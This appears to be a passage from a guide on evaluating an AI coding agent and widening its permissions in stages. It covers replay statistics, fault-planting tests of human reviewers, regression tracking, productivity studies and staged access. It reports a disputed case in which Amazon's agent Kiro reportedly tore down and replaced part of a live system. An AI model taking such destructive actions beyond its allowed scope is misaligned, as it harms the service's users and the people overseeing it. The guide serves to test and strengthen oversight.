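| Passes the hidden tests | 48 of 60 (80%) | 68 to 88% |
| Passes and reviewers accept it | 30 of 60 (50%) | 38 to 62% |
| Serious defect in an accepted patch | 0 of 30 | 0 to about 10% |

The first two intervals come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of changes and z is 1.96:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The last interval uses the rule of three.

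These results would justify letting the agent draft changes to a build script for an internal website, as long as a person approves each one. A bad change would probably stop the build, and someone could undo it within minutes. New changes have no hidden tests, so maintainers would have to review all 60 patches. If a review takes 20 minutes and writing a change takes 80, reviewing the 30 rejected patches wastes 10 hours. The 30 accepted patches each save an hour after review, so the agent saves 20 hours overall. It would still save time at an acceptance rate of 38 percent.

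The same results would not by themselves justify letting the agent change a brake controller. If the controller gets 40 changes a year, a serious defect rate of 10 percent would mean four serious defects. To lower the limit on that rate to one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 accepted changes without a serious defect, which may be more than the controller gets in its lifetime.

The upper limit for braking code is probably higher than 10 percent, because the 30 accepted patches come from the whole project. If only five of them concerned the brakes, it would be about 45 percent. The replay could justify a trial in which engineers use the agent to draft code or suggest tests, but they would still have to do every check that ISO 26262 requires.

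### Run chains of dependent changes

Next, the team should have the agent make perhaps ten consecutive changes from the project's history, starting each one from the code the agent produced for the previous change. The team should also have the agent make the same changes starting from the project's real code, as SWE-Milestone did. If the agent succeeds far more often from the real code, its own earlier work is causing the failures.

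Chains are expensive, and one early fault can spoil every change after it, so six chains of ten changes are closer to six independent results than to 60. The result will look too good if someone tidies the code between changes, or if the team scores only the new features. Running all the old tests at the end would reveal the regressions.

The team could measure how easy the finished code is to maintain by asking several developers to make the same further change, some to the agent's version and others to the human-written one, and comparing how long they take.

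### Plant faults to test the reviewers

The reviewers are the main safeguard against a bad patch, so the team has to test them too. Someone inserts known faults into good patches, such as a braking condition that ignores the driver's input, and counts how many the reviewers find. The test must use a separate copy of the project so that no planted fault can reach a product.

The results affect the upper limit that a clean record puts on the defect rate. In the invented example, suppose the group that checked the accepted patches finds 16 of 20 planted faults. If it is equally good at finding real ones, the limit is 12.5 percent (10/0.8) instead of 10 percent. If it finds only half of the planted faults, the limit rises to 20 percent.

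Reviewers may do worse as the number of patches grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's technical chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

| | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
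| Pull requests that a person reviewed (%) | 89 | 68 |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer (%) | 39 | 21 |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed (%) | 19 | 84 |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If people still reviewed 89 percent of pull requests in early 2025, the number that nobody reviewed has grown about ninefold. Open-source projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

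The share of faults that reviewers catch in a quiet week may be higher than the share they would catch in a busy one. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know they are being tested. The team can check this by comparing the time reviewers spend on each patch during the test with the time they normally take. The test should also include faults like those reviewers missed in the past, because obvious ones would make the review look more effective than it is.

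### Track regressions for months

Some faults appear only once the software is in use, like the LED bug that stayed in Linux for four years. So the team should label every change an agent wrote, trace each later fault to the change that caused it, and compare how often agent and human changes in the same harm group cause regressions.

Comparing the agent's regression rate with that of human developers takes a lot of data. If 2 percent of human changes cause a regression and 4 percent of the agent's do, the team needs about 1,100 changes of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 100 agent changes a month, collecting enough would take 11 months.

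The company that He and colleagues studied had no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent.

However, reverts are a weak measure of safety, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change. In their study, He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. A team can find out for its own project by recording where each fault came from.

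The gain also varied with the age of the repository. Using AI was associated with 44 percent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12 percent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, a company with a 15-year-old control system has little reason to expect the average gain.

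### Check whether the work gets faster

An agent that writes patches quickly can still slow a team down if people spend too long checking and repairing them. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent.

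METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers from the original trial and 4 percent less for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

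METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore out of date, but the follow-up doesn't give a reliable estimate to replace it.

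A company that runs its own trial will also measure too small a gain if developers keep the tasks best suited to AI out of it. The team should list the tasks before anyone decides which to include, and count the time until a change is accepted, including review and repair.

Faster coding also doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits rose by as much as 180 percent, but projects rose by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because those agents can't release software themselves.

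Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work such as review, which AI has not sped up as much. Their model combines AI output A with human effort H. With their estimate of how poorly one replaces the other, and with equal weights, which are an assumption made here for illustration, the formula is:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H are both 1, output is 1. Tripling A, the AI output, raises this by 24 percent, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 percent. Brake software needs more human checking than a typical GitHub project, so the gain there could be smaller. However, the study doesn't cover internal company software and measures quality only indirectly.

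### What caused Amazon's outages

Two sets of outages at Amazon show how hard it can be to establish AI's part in a failure. In December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, resolve an issue without intervention, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, says Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system.

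Amazon blames user error. It says that someone had set up a role with the wrong access rights, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the incident affected only one service in one of 39 regions. It has since required peer review for access to live systems. Both accounts are compatible with an agent that did the damage because people had given it too much access. Either way, a test of the agent's patches would probably have missed the risk, because the failure came from an action on a running system.

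The causes of several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 are more disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note, seen by the Financial Times, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this reference was gone from the note before the meeting it was written for.

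Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has an interest in defending its tools, but the note the newspaper saw doesn't establish what caused each outage either.

Later summaries can make a disputed cause look settled. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists Amazon's cloud services among those affected, which Amazon denies. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that one of the March outages led to 6.3 million lost orders, but the number of lost orders is not evidence of what caused the outage.

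None of these accounts establishes that AI-written code caused a production failure, but they suggest two additions to the replay. The team should leave outdated documents in the test environment to see whether the agent trusts them, and check what the agent tries to do when its access rights are too broad.

### Widen permission in stages

A team can give an agent more freedom in one harm group at a time, instead of either banning it or trusting it completely.

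| What the agent may do | Evidence needed first | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Report possible faults and suggest tests | A trial in which most reports are worth reading | Developers start ignoring the reports |
| Draft patches that a person must approve | Replay, blind review and planted faults | Reviewers fall behind or miss more planted faults |
| Merge low-harm changes after automatic checks | Successful chains and months of regression data | More regressions than human changes cause |
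| Act on a live low-harm system | Tests of its access limits and of a quick way to undo its actions | Any attempt to go beyond its limits |

In the invented example, the agent could draft changes to the website's build script now and might later merge them itself. It could draft changes to the brake controller only within the full safety process, and could not merge them.

A stage can look successful because people give the agent only easy work. If the agent's tasks are getting smaller while its success rate rises, the team should compare it with human developers on tasks of similar size. The number of reported faults can also be low because fewer people are looking for them.

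The team should repeat the replay whenever the model, harness or instructions change, and hold back some past changes for these repeats. If the team has rewritten the instructions until the agent does well on the original 60 changes, another good score on those 60 is little evidence of how well the agent will handle a new change.
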